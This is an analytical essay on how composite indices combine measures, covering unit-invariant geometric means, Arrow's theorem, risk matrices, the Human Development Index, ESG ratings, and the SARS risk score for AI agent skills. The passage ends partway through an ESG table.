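An overseer who doesn't know the right trade-off rate can still ask for a ranking that doesn't depend on the choice of units. Welsch uses Dutch pollution data from 1980 and 1985 to illustrate how units can change a ranking. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The average of the two figures fell from 258 to 255. But if phosphorus is measured in units of 100 tonnes, its figures are 3,060 and 3,100, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls in both cases, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the original units and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the smaller phosphorus unit.

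A change of unit multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Moving an upper goalpost has the same effect as long as the lower one is at zero, because a 16-hour goalpost amounts to measuring tasks in units of 16 hours. This is why B stays above A in the first two columns of the table. The scores still change, so the overseer has to convert the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 with the 16-hour goalpost becomes 0.71 with the 8-hour one.

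The mathematician János Aczél and colleagues proved in the 1980s that only products of powers behave this well. Suppose a formula $F$ combines two positive quantities with independent units, and a change of those units only changes the unit of the result:

$$F(r_1x_1,\, r_2x_2) = R(r_1, r_2)\, F(x_1, x_2)$$

Setting both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1 gives $R(r_1, r_2) = F(r_1, r_2)/F(1,1)$. If we write $G$ for $F/F(1,1)$, the equation becomes

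$$G(r_1x_1,\, r_2x_2) = G(r_1, r_2)\, G(x_1, x_2)$$

It follows that $G(x_1, x_2) = G(x_1, 1)\,G(1, x_2)$, so the formula is a product with one factor for each quantity. Each factor must itself satisfy $g(xy) = g(x)g(y)$, and the only continuous positive functions that do are powers. Hence

$$F(x_1, x_2) = a\, x_1^{c_1} x_2^{c_2}$$

and the same argument works for any number of quantities.

This theorem requires the combined score to have a ratio scale of its own, which is more than a ranking needs. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, required only that the ranking stay the same when the quantities' units change. They reached the same family of formulas for rankings that are continuous and respond to every quantity.

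Plotting each case by the logarithms of its two quantities shows why. A change of units slides all the points by the same amount in the same direction, and the ranking must stay the same. Suppose cases P and Q tie. Sliding both by the step from P to Q shows that Q ties with the point one step further on. The point halfway between P and Q must also tie with them. If it ranked above P, sliding both by half a step would show that Q ranks above it, and therefore above P, which contradicts the tie. Repeating this argument shows that every point on the line through P and Q ties. The tied cases therefore form parallel straight lines, and along each line a weighted product of the original quantities is constant.

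A compliance rate is on an absolute scale, so its unit isn't arbitrary. This leaves a little more freedom in how to rank models A and B. Multiplying the task length by any increasing function of the compliance rate would also give a ranking that doesn't depend on the unit of time.

### What the geometric mean assumes

The theorem identifies which formulas don't depend on units, but it can't show that their trade-offs are right. With equal exponents, doubling one quantity always cancels halving the other. A model that complied with 0.2% of harmful requests and finished 80-hour tasks would tie with model A, though an overseer might have good reasons not to rate them equally. Welsch acknowledges that the trade-offs built into the geometric mean may differ from what an index's designers believe.

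Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, say that one advantage of the geometric mean is that it penalises uneven scores. Their example is the Human Development Index, which switched to the geometric mean in 2010. A country with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3, while one with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5.

But the geometric mean penalizes uneven scores only if high scores are good. If high scores mean more risk, unevenness lowers the combined score, and a system with one severe risk and one negligible risk looks safer than a system with two moderate ones. For pollutant loads, the geometric mean seems less prudent than the average, although Welsch calls it relatively "prudent". Cutting one pollutant to a hundredth of its level can cancel out a hundredfold increase in another, however bad the second becomes.

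One remedy, used in Ba and colleagues' formula for panels of judge models, is to subtract each risk from 1, take the geometric mean of the resulting safety scores, and subtract that from 1. One severe risk then dominates the result. But a risk at the upper goalpost now has a safety score of 0, so the ranking depends on the goalposts again. Model B is riskier with the 16-hour goalpost (0.45 against 0.37), while model A is riskier with the 8-hour one (1.00 against 0.55).

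### Quantities without a fixed zero

In the last column of the table, the task scale starts at 3 hours, perhaps because the overseer considers shorter tasks harmless. Model A is 5 hours above that minimum and model B only 1 hour, so A's task score is five times B's instead of twice. This is enough to reverse the order of the geometric means.

Temperatures in Celsius have no natural zero. If each quantity has its own arbitrary unit and zero, the only continuous rankings that stay the same when those units and zeros change are the ones that depend on only one quantity. Welsch and other writers on the subject call such a ranking dictatorial.

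Suppose case P is higher on the first quantity and case Q is higher on the second. Choosing a new unit and zero for each quantity can turn their values into any other values in the same order. If a formula's ranking must not depend on these choices and it puts P first, then it must put the case with the higher first quantity first in every such conflict, even when that case is only slightly higher on the first quantity and far lower on the second.

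The same restriction applies to water quality indices that combine temperatures with pollutant loads. Welsch concludes that no such index can be meaningful.

If all the quantities share a unit, such as dollars, a weighted sum gives a stable ranking even if each has its own zero, because moving a zero adds the same amount to every case. If they share both a unit and a zero, many more rules give a stable ranking. Suppose three judges each score three replies on one interval scale, and we also want the same result whether we combine scores across judges first or across replies first. Marichal shows that, among rules that treat all scores alike and never give a lower result when a score rises, only the minimum, the maximum and the arithmetic mean meet this requirement, which rules out the median.

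### Ordinal ratings

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the aggregation rules that rank cases the same way after any strictly increasing rescaling of the ratings. Which rules qualify depends on whether the ratings share a scale.

Ratings share a scale if, for example, several judges apply the same severity rubric to one reply. In that case, the remaining continuous rules are combinations of minimums and maximums. A rule that also treats all judges alike must be an order statistic, which is the rating at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the second lowest, the median or the highest.

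Suppose two judges give a 2 and a 4, and a formula returns 3. Now relabel the scale so that 2 and 4 keep their numbers and 3 becomes 3.5. The formula should now return 3.5, but its inputs haven't changed, so it still returns 3. A rule that stays consistent under every such relabelling must therefore return one of the judges' ratings, not a value between them. Continuity prevents the rule from jumping from one judge's rating to another's, which leaves only minimums and maximums.

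Relabelling the scale also doesn't change which rating is most common, but the most common rating isn't continuous and can fall when a judge raises a rating. If five judges give 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, the most common rating is 3. If one judge raises a 3 to a 4, then 1 and 3 are equally common, and the result falls to 1 because Marichal and Mesiar use the lower rating in a tie.

Ratings of different things, such as severity and reversibility, each have their own scale, and anyone can relabel one scale without changing the others. By the same argument as for temperatures, only rules that follow a single rating still work after such relabelling. Marichal and Mesiar's theorems allow one exception, for scales whose end points are fixed. On such scales, a rule such as "treat any rating at the very top of its scale as an emergency, and otherwise go by severity" would still work, because relabelling the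 levels in between can't move a rating to or from the top.

People sometimes use the worst (highest) score instead of the average to be cautious. Taking the maximum still requires comparing unlike scores, even though it doesn't add them, so the problem of unlike scales remains. In the table, B has the higher maximum with the 16-hour goalpost because its compliance score of 0.6 exceeds A's task score of 0.5. With the 8-hour goalpost, A's task score is 1, so A has the higher maximum.

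Separate thresholds for each quantity do not have this problem. With the 16-hour goalpost, the maximum is at least 0.5 exactly when compliance is at least 5% or task length is at least 8 hours. With the 8-hour goalpost, the same rule requires a threshold of 0.5 for compliance and 1 for task length, so no single threshold on the maximum can express it.

The table summarises these results for continuous rules that never fall when a quantity rises.

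| What is arbitrary | Rules that give a stable ranking | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unit for each quantity | Weighted products, including the geometric mean | Loads of two pollutants with no known trade-off rate |
| One shared unit and a separate zero for each quantity | Weighted sums | Dollar balances counted from different starting points |
| A separate unit and zero for each quantity | Following one quantity | Temperature and estimated ability |
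| The labels of one shared ordinal scale | Minimums, maximums, medians and other order statistics | Several judges using one rubric |
| The labels of separate ordinal scales | Following one rating, apart from special treatment of fixed end points | Severity and reversibility |

### The SARS score for agent skills

The risk score for agent skills in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* is called SARS (Skill Agentic Risk Score). It adds up five ratings from 0 to 3:

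$$\text{SARS} = \frac{2h + 1.5d + 1.5i + 2s + 2c}{2.7}$$

Here $h$ is how easily hostile text can hijack the skill, $d$ is how sensitive the data the skill can reach is, $i$ is how hard its actions are to reverse, $s$ is how far damage could spread, and $c$ is how much more dangerous the skill becomes when combined with other skills.

A skill rated 2 on all five criteria scores 6.67, while one rated 3, 0, 3, 3 and 0 scores 6.11. The second skill puts users' text straight into its own instructions, acts irreversibly and can harm outsiders, but it handles only public data and gains nothing from other skills.

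The paper defines the levels in words. For irreversibility, 0 means that the skill only reads, 1 that its actions are easy to undo, 2 that they are only partly reversible, and 3 that they are permanent. These descriptions don't imply that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the others. Suppose we call the top level 4 instead of 3 on all five dimensions, and divide by 3.6 so that the maximum is still 10. The first skill now scores 5.00 and the second still scores 6.11, which reverses their order.

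The relabelling also affects which skills reach 7.0, where the score falls into the "malicious" band. A skill with four ratings of 2 and a 3 for combination drops from 7.41 to 6.11. Converting the threshold can't repair this. A skill with ratings of 3 for hijacking, spread and combination, and 0 for the other two, scores 6.67 with either set of labels, which was below the threshold. A new threshold would have to be no higher than 6.11 to catch the first of these skills and above 6.67 to spare the second. (In the paper, a skill must also misbehave in an isolated test environment before the system finally calls it malicious.)

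Ranking skills by their highest rating would give the same order if all five scales were relabelled in the same way, but each scale defines its ratings separately, so the same number can mean different things on different scales. A skill that sends a message gets a 3 for irreversibility, while a skill that could affect every user of an online service gets only a 2 for spread. If their other ratings are lower, the skill that sends a message ranks as riskier, and few people would agree with that ranking.

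The paper gives data sensitivity and irreversibility a weight of 1.5 instead of 2 because they amplify the damage from an attack but don't give an attacker a way in. This is also a reason to doubt the sum, since amplification suggests multiplying rather than adding. In the sum, each level of irreversibility adds 0.56 points, even for a skill that nobody can hijack.

The choice of formula matters less when the ratings on different dimensions agree. In the paper's tests, the harmless skills had lower average ratings than every category of malicious skill on all five dimensions, so most reasonable formulas would separate typical harmless skills from typical malicious ones. The scores varied widely with the choice of judge. Four judge models rated the same set of skills, and their average SARS scores ranged from 1.74 to 5.57.

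### Arrow's theorem and Sen's response

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that leads to the same dictatorial result. Suppose at least two voters each rank three or more options, and a rule combines their rankings into one. Arrow showed that no rule can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent ranking for every possible set of votes;
- rank one option above another whenever all voters do;
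- rank any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two;
- avoid having a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to AI benchmarks, treating metrics as the voters and AI models as the options.

A scoring formula that uses only a model's own measurements always gives a consistent ranking, and adding other models can't change the order of two existing ones. If the formula also depends only on how each measure orders the models, and ranks a model higher when it is higher on every measure, it meets Arrow's first three conditions, so one measure must be a dictator. Weighted products and sums avoid this because they use more information than the order of the models.

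The economist Amartya Sen argued that rankings alone can be too little information for combining the welfare levels of different people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen thought that a planner may need measurements of welfare that are comparable between people. Arrow, however, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

Sen also showed that measuring welfare more precisely doesn't help if it can't be compared between people. If each person's welfare has its own unit and zero, as temperature scales do, any rule that meets Arrow's conditions still lets one person dictate the group's ranking. Adding up welfare requires a common unit, while giving priority to the worst-off person requires comparing levels. An overseer that averages risk scores therefore assumes they share a unit, and one that takes the worst score assumes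 their levels can be compared.

### Cases where majority ranking works

Some critics instead reject one of Arrow's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports the view that requiring a procedure to satisfy them all is unreasonable. Gordienko and colleagues drop the requirement that a rule work for every possible set of rankings, because real metrics tend to be related.

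Gordienko and colleagues mainly use HELM's results for 23 language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and on length of output, where shorter is better. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three metrics, so majority voting produces a cycle. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

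Majority comparisons can also contradict each other over time. In an example from Welsch, three pollutants have levels of 2, 6 and 3 in the first period, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two of the three pollutants rise from the first period to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, yet two are lower in the third period than in the first.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but makes the result depend on which other models are included. In world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third and GPT-3.5 fifth among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Such reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

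Gordienko and colleagues describe three conditions that each guarantee a consistent majority ranking (the first two also require an odd number of metrics):

- Single-peaked rankings: one can line the models up so that each metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of models splits into two groups such that every metric ranks one group entirely above or entirely below the other.
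- Near-consensus: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

On questions about human ageing, for instance, a newer GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on speed, and an older GPT-4 on length. If the models are placed in a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle, the rankings are single-peaked, because the older GPT-4 is never ranked last. It beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

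They tested 3,486 combinations of three to five models and three to six metrics. In 46.5% of these, at least one condition held in all 57 subjects. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the majority ranking was consistent in 94% of all cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. (The cycles in 51 subjects are compatible with this, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to count.)

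The results depend heavily on which metrics are combined. With three versions of accuracy, the majority ranking was always consistent. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was consistent 81% of the time, and the rankings were single-peaked only 40% of the time. Majority ranking is thus most dependable when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when an overseer can choose most easily. In another collection of 80 datasets, only four met any of the three conditions, although 40 had a consistent majority ranking.

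If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest reporting the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it doesn't produce a risk score to compare with a threshold. It also can't choose between models A and B, because each is worse on one of the two measures.

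### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, each divided into levels. A common version multiplies the two ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) discusses a fuel-leak example from the risk analyst Tony Cox and colleagues in which a matrix ranks two risks in the wrong order.

Suppose likelihood gets a score of 1 below 1%, 2 from 1% to 10%, and 3 above 10%. Severity gets a score of 1 below \$10,000, 2 from \$10,000 to \$100,000, and 3 above \$100,000.

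| Hazard | Likelihood × severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of losing \$110,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 | \$2,200 |
| 9% chance of losing \$90,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | \$8,100 |
| 0.9% chance of losing \$100 million | 1 × 3 = 3 | \$900,000 |
| 50% chance of losing \$1,000 | 3 × 1 = 3 | \$500 |

The matrix ranks the first three hazards in the opposite order from their expected losses. It also gives the rare \$100 million loss the same score as the frequent \$1,000 loss, because the top severity level has no upper limit.

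Multiplying is the right way to combine a probability with an amount of money, but these ratings are only labels for ranges. Each range starts at about ten times the value of the one before, so the ratings behave more like logarithms, and adding them would make more sense. Adding them would still rank the first hazard above the second and leave the last two tied, because the ratings omit differences within each range.

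## Evidence from the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score for each country. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. UNDP has kept the three components but changed the formula several times. Because the data are public, anyone can change one step of the calculation and see which countries change rank.

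### From raw data to a score

The goalposts in the table below come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), and the figures for India in 2025 come from Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026). Expected schooling is the number of years of school a child starting school can expect to receive, and mean schooling is the average number of years that adults aged 25 and over received. Income is gross national income per person, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

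| Raw measure | Lower goalpost | Upper goalpost | India | India's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 20 years | 85 years | 72.5 years | 0.808 |
| Expected schooling | 0 years | 18 years | 13 years | 0.722 |
| Mean schooling | 0 years | 15 years | 7.3 years | 0.487 |
| Income | \$100 | \$75,000 | \$10,332 | 0.701 |

UNDP has a reason for each goalpost, though some reasons are better than others. No country in the 20th century had a life expectancy below 20, and 18 years of schooling is enough for a master's degree in most countries. The upper goalpost for income is meant to stop income above \$75,000 from directly raising a country's score. Nine countries were above it in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore, so the index doesn't distinguish between their incomes.

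The two schooling scores are averaged with the ordinary arithmetic mean, which gives India 0.604 for education. For income, UNDP takes logarithms first:

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}332 - \ln 100}{\ln 75{,}000 - \ln 100} = 0.701$$

The Human Development Index uses the logarithm of income, on the grounds that an extra dollar does less to expand what people can do or be when their income is already high. Under this formula, doubling a country's income adds about 0.105 to its income score, whether it starts at \$1,000 or \$30,000. Without the logarithm, India would score 0.137 for income.

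The last step is the geometric mean of the three components:

$$\text{HDI} = (0.808 \times 0.604 \times 0.701)^{1/3} = 0.699$$

UNDP's published score for India is 0.700. Rounding in the published inputs is enough to explain the difference, which matters only because UNDP classes a country's human development as "high" from 0.700 upward.

All the inputs are national averages, so even before they are normalised they omit how each quantity is distributed within a country. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers each component according to how unequally it is distributed, which reduces India's score by 30%, to 0.490. Even this version can't show whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled, because for many countries no single survey covers all three.

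### What changed in 2010 and afterwards

Until 2009 the index was an arithmetic mean and measured education by adult literacy and school enrolment. In 2010 UNDP switched to the geometric mean, replaced both education indicators with years of schooling, and replaced gross domestic product with gross national income.

The first reports took the goalposts from the best and worst countries in the data. UNDP used fixed goalposts from 1994, but in 2010 it went back to observed maxima, this time the highest values any country had reached since 1980. According to *New HDI 2010*, a school handout on the changes, the income goalposts that year were \$163 and \$108,211, both observed values. UNDP returned to fixed maxima in 2014.

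A comparison of the published rankings before and after 2010 therefore mixes the effects of new data, new goalposts and a new formula. Some of these effects can be separated algebraically. Moving an upper goalpost doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean unless scores are clipped. The upper goalpost for life expectancy was 83.2 years in 2010 and is now 85. That change alone lowers every HDI score by about 0.9%. A country at 0.700 would fall to 0.693, below a fixed threshold of 0.700, but its rank would stay the same.

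Education is an exception, because UNDP now averages the two schooling scores arithmetically. The goalposts of 18 and 15 years therefore make one year of mean schooling count as much as 1.2 years of expected schooling. The lower goalposts for life expectancy and income can also change the ranking, as in the earlier example of the two AI models.

Applying both means to the same component scores isolates the effect of the new mean. The figures for Nepal and Benin are UNDP's worked examples for 2023, and those for Zimbabwe use the data and goalposts of the 2010 report.

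| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.808 | 0.604 | 0.701 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Nepal | 0.775 | 0.534 | 0.582 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Benin | 0.628 | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

For the first three countries, the two means give scores that differ by 0.01 or less. Mehmet Pinar compared the means in 2022 and also found similar scores for most countries. Zimbabwe loses more than half of its score under the geometric mean because its income, \$176, was barely above the lower goalpost of \$163. UNDP adopted the geometric mean so that a country could no longer make up for a fall in one component with an equal rise in another, but most countries' components are even enough that this makes little difference.

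### Rankings under other formulas

UNDP has also changed how it treats income. From 1991 to 1998, it used a formula based on the work of the economist Anthony Atkinson, under which income above roughly \$5,000 counted for very little. In 1999 it went back to the logarithm, which discounts high incomes less. Qatar and Brunei rose in the table that year, while Turkey and Tunisia fell.

To find out how much of a country's movement in the rankings came from this change of formula, one can recalculate every table from 1991 to 2009 with the Atkinson formula throughout, then with the logarithm throughout, leaving the other components alone. One can then test whether each country's ranks in 1999–2009 differ significantly from its ranks in 1991–1998. For 109 of 167 countries (65%), the published tables and both recalculations give the same result. For another 30, only one recalculation agrees with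 the published tables, and for the remaining 28, neither does. Brazil's rank changes significantly in both the published and the logarithmic tables, but in opposite directions.

This is good evidence about the effect of scale, because the indicators and weights did not change. The shifts in rank may be small, since a shift of a few places can be statistically significant if it lasts for years. But a minister in one of those 58 countries checking whether the country had overtaken its neighbours would have got an answer that depended on how UNDP converted income.

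A more drastic test ignores the distances between countries and uses only their order on each component. A Condorcet ranking does this by treating the three components as voters, as in the majority rankings of AI models above. A country beats another if it scores higher on at least two components. If the majorities form a cycle, one can choose the ranking that agrees with them as far as possible. Whether UNDP takes the logarithm of income makes no difference to the result, because the logarithm keeps countries in the same order.

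Applied to the 189 countries in the 2020 report, with almost exactly equal weights for the three components, this method leaves only five countries where they were:

| Change in rank | Countries | Share of all countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 places | 104 | 55% |
| At least 10 places | 52 | 27.5% |
| At least 19 places | 11 | 5.8% |

Singapore rises from 11th to 3rd. It scores higher than nearly every other country on life expectancy and income, and its weaker education score no longer lowers its rank. Morocco rises from 121st to 94th. The Bahamas, whose high income score had offset weaker health and education scores, drops 30 places. Most of the largest changes are in the middle of the table, where many countries have similar scores.

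Both rankings use the same indicators and nearly the same weights, so the changes in rank come from how the components are combined. This doesn't settle whether the Condorcet ranking is better. Its supporters like that a high income can't make up for poor health. But it would also put a country whose people live a week longer and earn \$10 more ahead of one whose people have three more years of schooling. It ignores how large the differences are, which most people would want to know.

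### Weights and correlated components

The HDI weights its three components equally, and nobody has a strong argument that it should. James Foster, Mark McGillivray and Suman Seth proposed a test of which comparisons depend on this choice. Their test starts with the official weights and allows a share $r$ of the total weight to be redistributed among the components in any way. A comparison is robust at $r$ if no such redistribution reverses it.

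For a weighted arithmetic mean, the critic's best move is to put the whole share on the component where the trailing country has its largest lead. If the leader is ahead by $A$ overall and the trailing country's largest lead on a single component is $B$, the order survives as long as

$$r \le \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Nepal is ahead of Benin on all three components, so $B$ is zero and no choice of weights can put Benin first. UNDP's worked example for Ecuador, which compares men and women, is at the other extreme:

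| Group in Ecuador, 2023 | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.887 | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.779 | 0.776 |
| Men | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.781 | 0.777 |

Men lead by about 0.0013 on the arithmetic mean. Women's largest lead is 0.024 in education, so moving a little over 5% of the weight to education is enough to put women ahead.

The goalposts matter even more here. UNDP uses 22.5 and 87.5 years for women's life expectancy and 17.5 and 82.5 for men's, because it estimates that women have a biological advantage of five years on average. The resulting geometric means are 0.776 for women and 0.777 for men. With the usual 20 and 85 for both, they would be 0.787 and 0.766. The adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to measure how society treats men and women, but the means are nearly equal only because UNDP assumes that women should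 live five years longer.

Foster and his colleagues applied their test to the HDI, the Index of Economic Freedom and the Environmental Performance Index, and the HDI's comparisons held up best. The reason is that countries with long lives also tend to have more schooling and higher incomes. Suppose that any two components put 80% of country pairs in the same order. Let $s$ be the share of country pairs on which all three components agree. On every other pair, two components agree and the third dissents. There are three ways to match up two components, so the average number of matches that agree is

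$$3s + (1-s) = 1 + 2s$$

This must equal $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$, so $s = 0.7$. Thus 70% of the comparisons have the same result whatever the weights. If the components were unrelated and agreed half of the time, the figure would be 25%.

When an index's components are highly correlated, changing their weights can move the ranking only so far. But McGillivray argued in 1991 that the HDI was largely redundant because it added little to what its separate components already showed. A stable ranking offers some reassurance to people who worry about the weights, though it is not evidence that the weights are right.

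### The price of a year of life

The formula implies a trade-off rate between the components even when the ranking barely moves. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income would raise a country's score under the 2010 formula by as much as one more year of life expectancy. The answer ranged from 51 cents in Zimbabwe to almost \$9,000 in the richest countries.

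The calculation is short. Let $T$ be life expectancy, $Y$ income and $L$ the lower goalpost for income. One more year of life raises the health score by a proportion $1/(T-20)$, and one more dollar raises the income score by a proportion $1/(Y \ln(Y/L))$. Since the geometric mean responds equally to equal proportional changes in its components, a year of life is worth

$$\frac{Y \ln(Y/L)}{T-20}$$

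dollars. With the arithmetic mean, it is worth

$$\frac{Y \ln(U/L)}{R}$$

where $U$ is the upper goalpost for income and $R$ the distance between the goalposts for life expectancy. The table gives both values. The last row is a made-up rich country, and the rows for Benin, India and the rich country use today's goalposts.

| Case | Income | Life expectancy | One year of life, geometric mean | One year of life, arithmetic mean |
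|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2010 goalposts | \$176 | 47 | \$0.50 | \$18 |
| Zimbabwe, with \$100 as the lower income goalpost | \$176 | 47 | \$3.69 | \$19 |
| Benin | \$3,806 | 60.8 | \$339 | \$388 |
| India | \$10,332 | 72.5 | \$913 | \$1,052 |
| Rich country | \$60,000 | 82 | \$6,191 | \$6,111 |

Most of the gap between rich and poor countries in the HDI's implied value of a year of life comes from the logarithm of income, not the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about 10% of income everywhere, so it is worth hundreds of times as much in a country that is hundreds of times as rich. The old HDI also valued a year of life in proportion to income. The geometric mean makes a large additional difference only for countries with incomes near the lower goalpost. In Zimbabwe, it cut the value of a year from \$18 to 50 cents. UNDP lowered that goalpost to \$100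 in 2011, which by itself would have raised Zimbabwe's value about sevenfold.

Ravallion worried about incentives and public judgement. If life expectancy in a very poor country fell because its health system had collapsed, a little economic growth could still raise its HDI. In Zimbabwe, growth of 0.3% would have offset a one-year fall in life expectancy. He also thought the index gave schooling far too much weight. Under today's formula, one more year of mean schooling raises India's HDI by the same amount as an extra \$2,640 of income per person, which is 26% of the average. Economists usually estimate that a year of schooling raises earnings by about 10%, though schooling may also be valuable for other reasons. Ravallion preferred a formula by Satya Chakravarty, which raises each component to a power before averaging and still prevents perfect substitution.

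Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, replying for UNDP in 2011, argued that Ravallion's figures are not values of life. They said the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and should not be read as a welfare function for governments to maximise. On this view, the dollar figure for a year of life is low in a poor country because an extra dollar adds so much to people's capabilities there, not because poor people's lives count for less in the index.

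This is partly right. Compared with an arithmetic mean on the same goalposts, the 2010 formula made an extra dollar in Zimbabwe count for about 12 times as much. But it also made an extra year of life count for only a third as much, 0.0017 points instead of 0.0053, because the country's other scores were low. Together these two changes account for the whole drop in the implied value of a year of life, from \$18 to 50 cents. A dollar counted for so much because Zimbabwe's income of \$176 happened to be close to the lower goalpost of \$163, itself an observed Zimbabwean income, and not because anyone had found that a dollar expands people's capabilities that much.

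A government that wants to climb the HDI ranking faces the formula's trade-off rates even if UNDP didn't intend the index to be maximised, so that defence doesn't help much either. Ravallion's more modest request, that UNDP state the rates openly, seems hard to refuse.

### Countries at the cutoffs

Since 2014, UNDP has sorted countries into four groups using HDI thresholds of 0.550, 0.700 and 0.800. It calculated these by applying the HDI formula to the quartiles of each indicator over 2004–2013, so 0.700 is the score of a hypothetical country at the median on every indicator in that decade. The label "high human development" therefore means "better than the middle of the world around 2008", and there is no reason to think that people's lives change in any particular way at 0.700.

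India reached 0.700, the threshold for the "high" group, in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), after nearly two decades in the "medium" group. According to *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, by the Indian politician Bhagatkar (2026), the previous year's report had given India 0.685 for 2023. The new report revised that to 0.692, and put 2024 at 0.699 and 2025 at 0.700. The revision to 2023 was thus seven times as large as the gain in 2025 that moved India into the high group. India would have needed an income about 15% higher to gain 0.007 from income alone.

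*India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) reports that India ranked 127th in both 2024 and 2025. Cabo Verde, one place above, rose from 0.700 to 0.703. Both results are valid, but a headline about India's development group would give readers quite a different impression of the year from one about its rank.

Forecasts of when HDI will cross a threshold are also sensitive to rounding. UNDP reports that the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, and that at this pace the world will reach the "very high" milestone around 2060 instead of around 2030. The world's HDI is 0.764, which is 0.036 below the threshold of 0.800. A rise reported as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015 before rounding. Closing the gap would take 72 years at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one. UNDP can work from unrounded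 data, but a reader who has only the published figures can only place the date between 2049 and 2097.

In *Classification, Detection and Consequences of Data Error* (2011), Hendrik Wolff, Howard Chong and Maximilian Auffhammer studied the cutoffs in the older version of the index, which divided countries into three groups at 0.5 and 0.8. They found that up to 11% of countries could be in the wrong group because of later data updates, up to 21% because of revisions to the formula, and up to 34% because of where the thresholds were placed.

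The first figure is the most reliable, because a corrected life expectancy is presumably closer to the truth than the original. The third is harder to interpret, because judging that a threshold put a country in the wrong group requires some idea of where the threshold should have been, and we can't get that from the raw measures. Still, comparing the figures shows that the index designers' choices could misplace more countries than bad data did.

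The drug company Merck used these groups to set discounts on HIV medicines in developing countries. Its lowest prices went to countries in the low group, and to countries in the medium group where at least 1% of adults had HIV. A poor country that moved from low to medium because the formula was revised could lose the lowest price if its HIV rate was below 1%, even though its people were no richer or healthier.

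## Evidence from ESG ratings

Companies that sell environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings reveal much less about their data and formulas than UNDP does about the HDI. An ESG rating is a composite index that combines measures such as a company's carbon emissions, workplace injuries and board independence. Investors use these ratings to decide which shares to hold, and several raters compete for their business.

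### Three scales for the same facts

Refinitiv, now part of the London Stock Exchange Group, uses percentile ranks from 0 to 100. It ranks a company's environmental and social record against those of other companies in its industry, but its governance against that of other companies in its country. It therefore ranks a German carmaker's emissions against those of Japanese carmakers, and its board against those of German banks.

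MSCI takes a weighted average of a company's scores on the issues it considers important for the industry. It then uses a low and a high benchmark for the industry to rescale this average to an industry-adjusted score from 0 to 10. Finally, it converts that score to one of seven letter grades from CCC to AAA.

Sustainalytics estimates a company's unmanaged risk, which is its exposure to ESG problems minus the part that its policies deal with. A lower score is better, and 40 or more counts as "severe". The scale is meant to be absolute, so an oil company and a software company with the same score should carry the same amount of risk.

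Suppose an oil company manages 60% of the risk it could manage, more than any of its nine rivals. A software company manages only 30%, less than eight of its nine rivals. The oil company's total exposure is 60 points and the software company's is 20, and each could manage at most 80% of its exposure. The oil company's unmanaged risk is $60 - 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 60 = 31.2$. The table applies simplified versions of the three scales, with industry benchmarks of 40% and 65% for oil and 25% and 50% for software.

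| Scale | Oil company | Software company | Oil company after five rivals narrowly overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank within industry | 95 | 15 | 45 |
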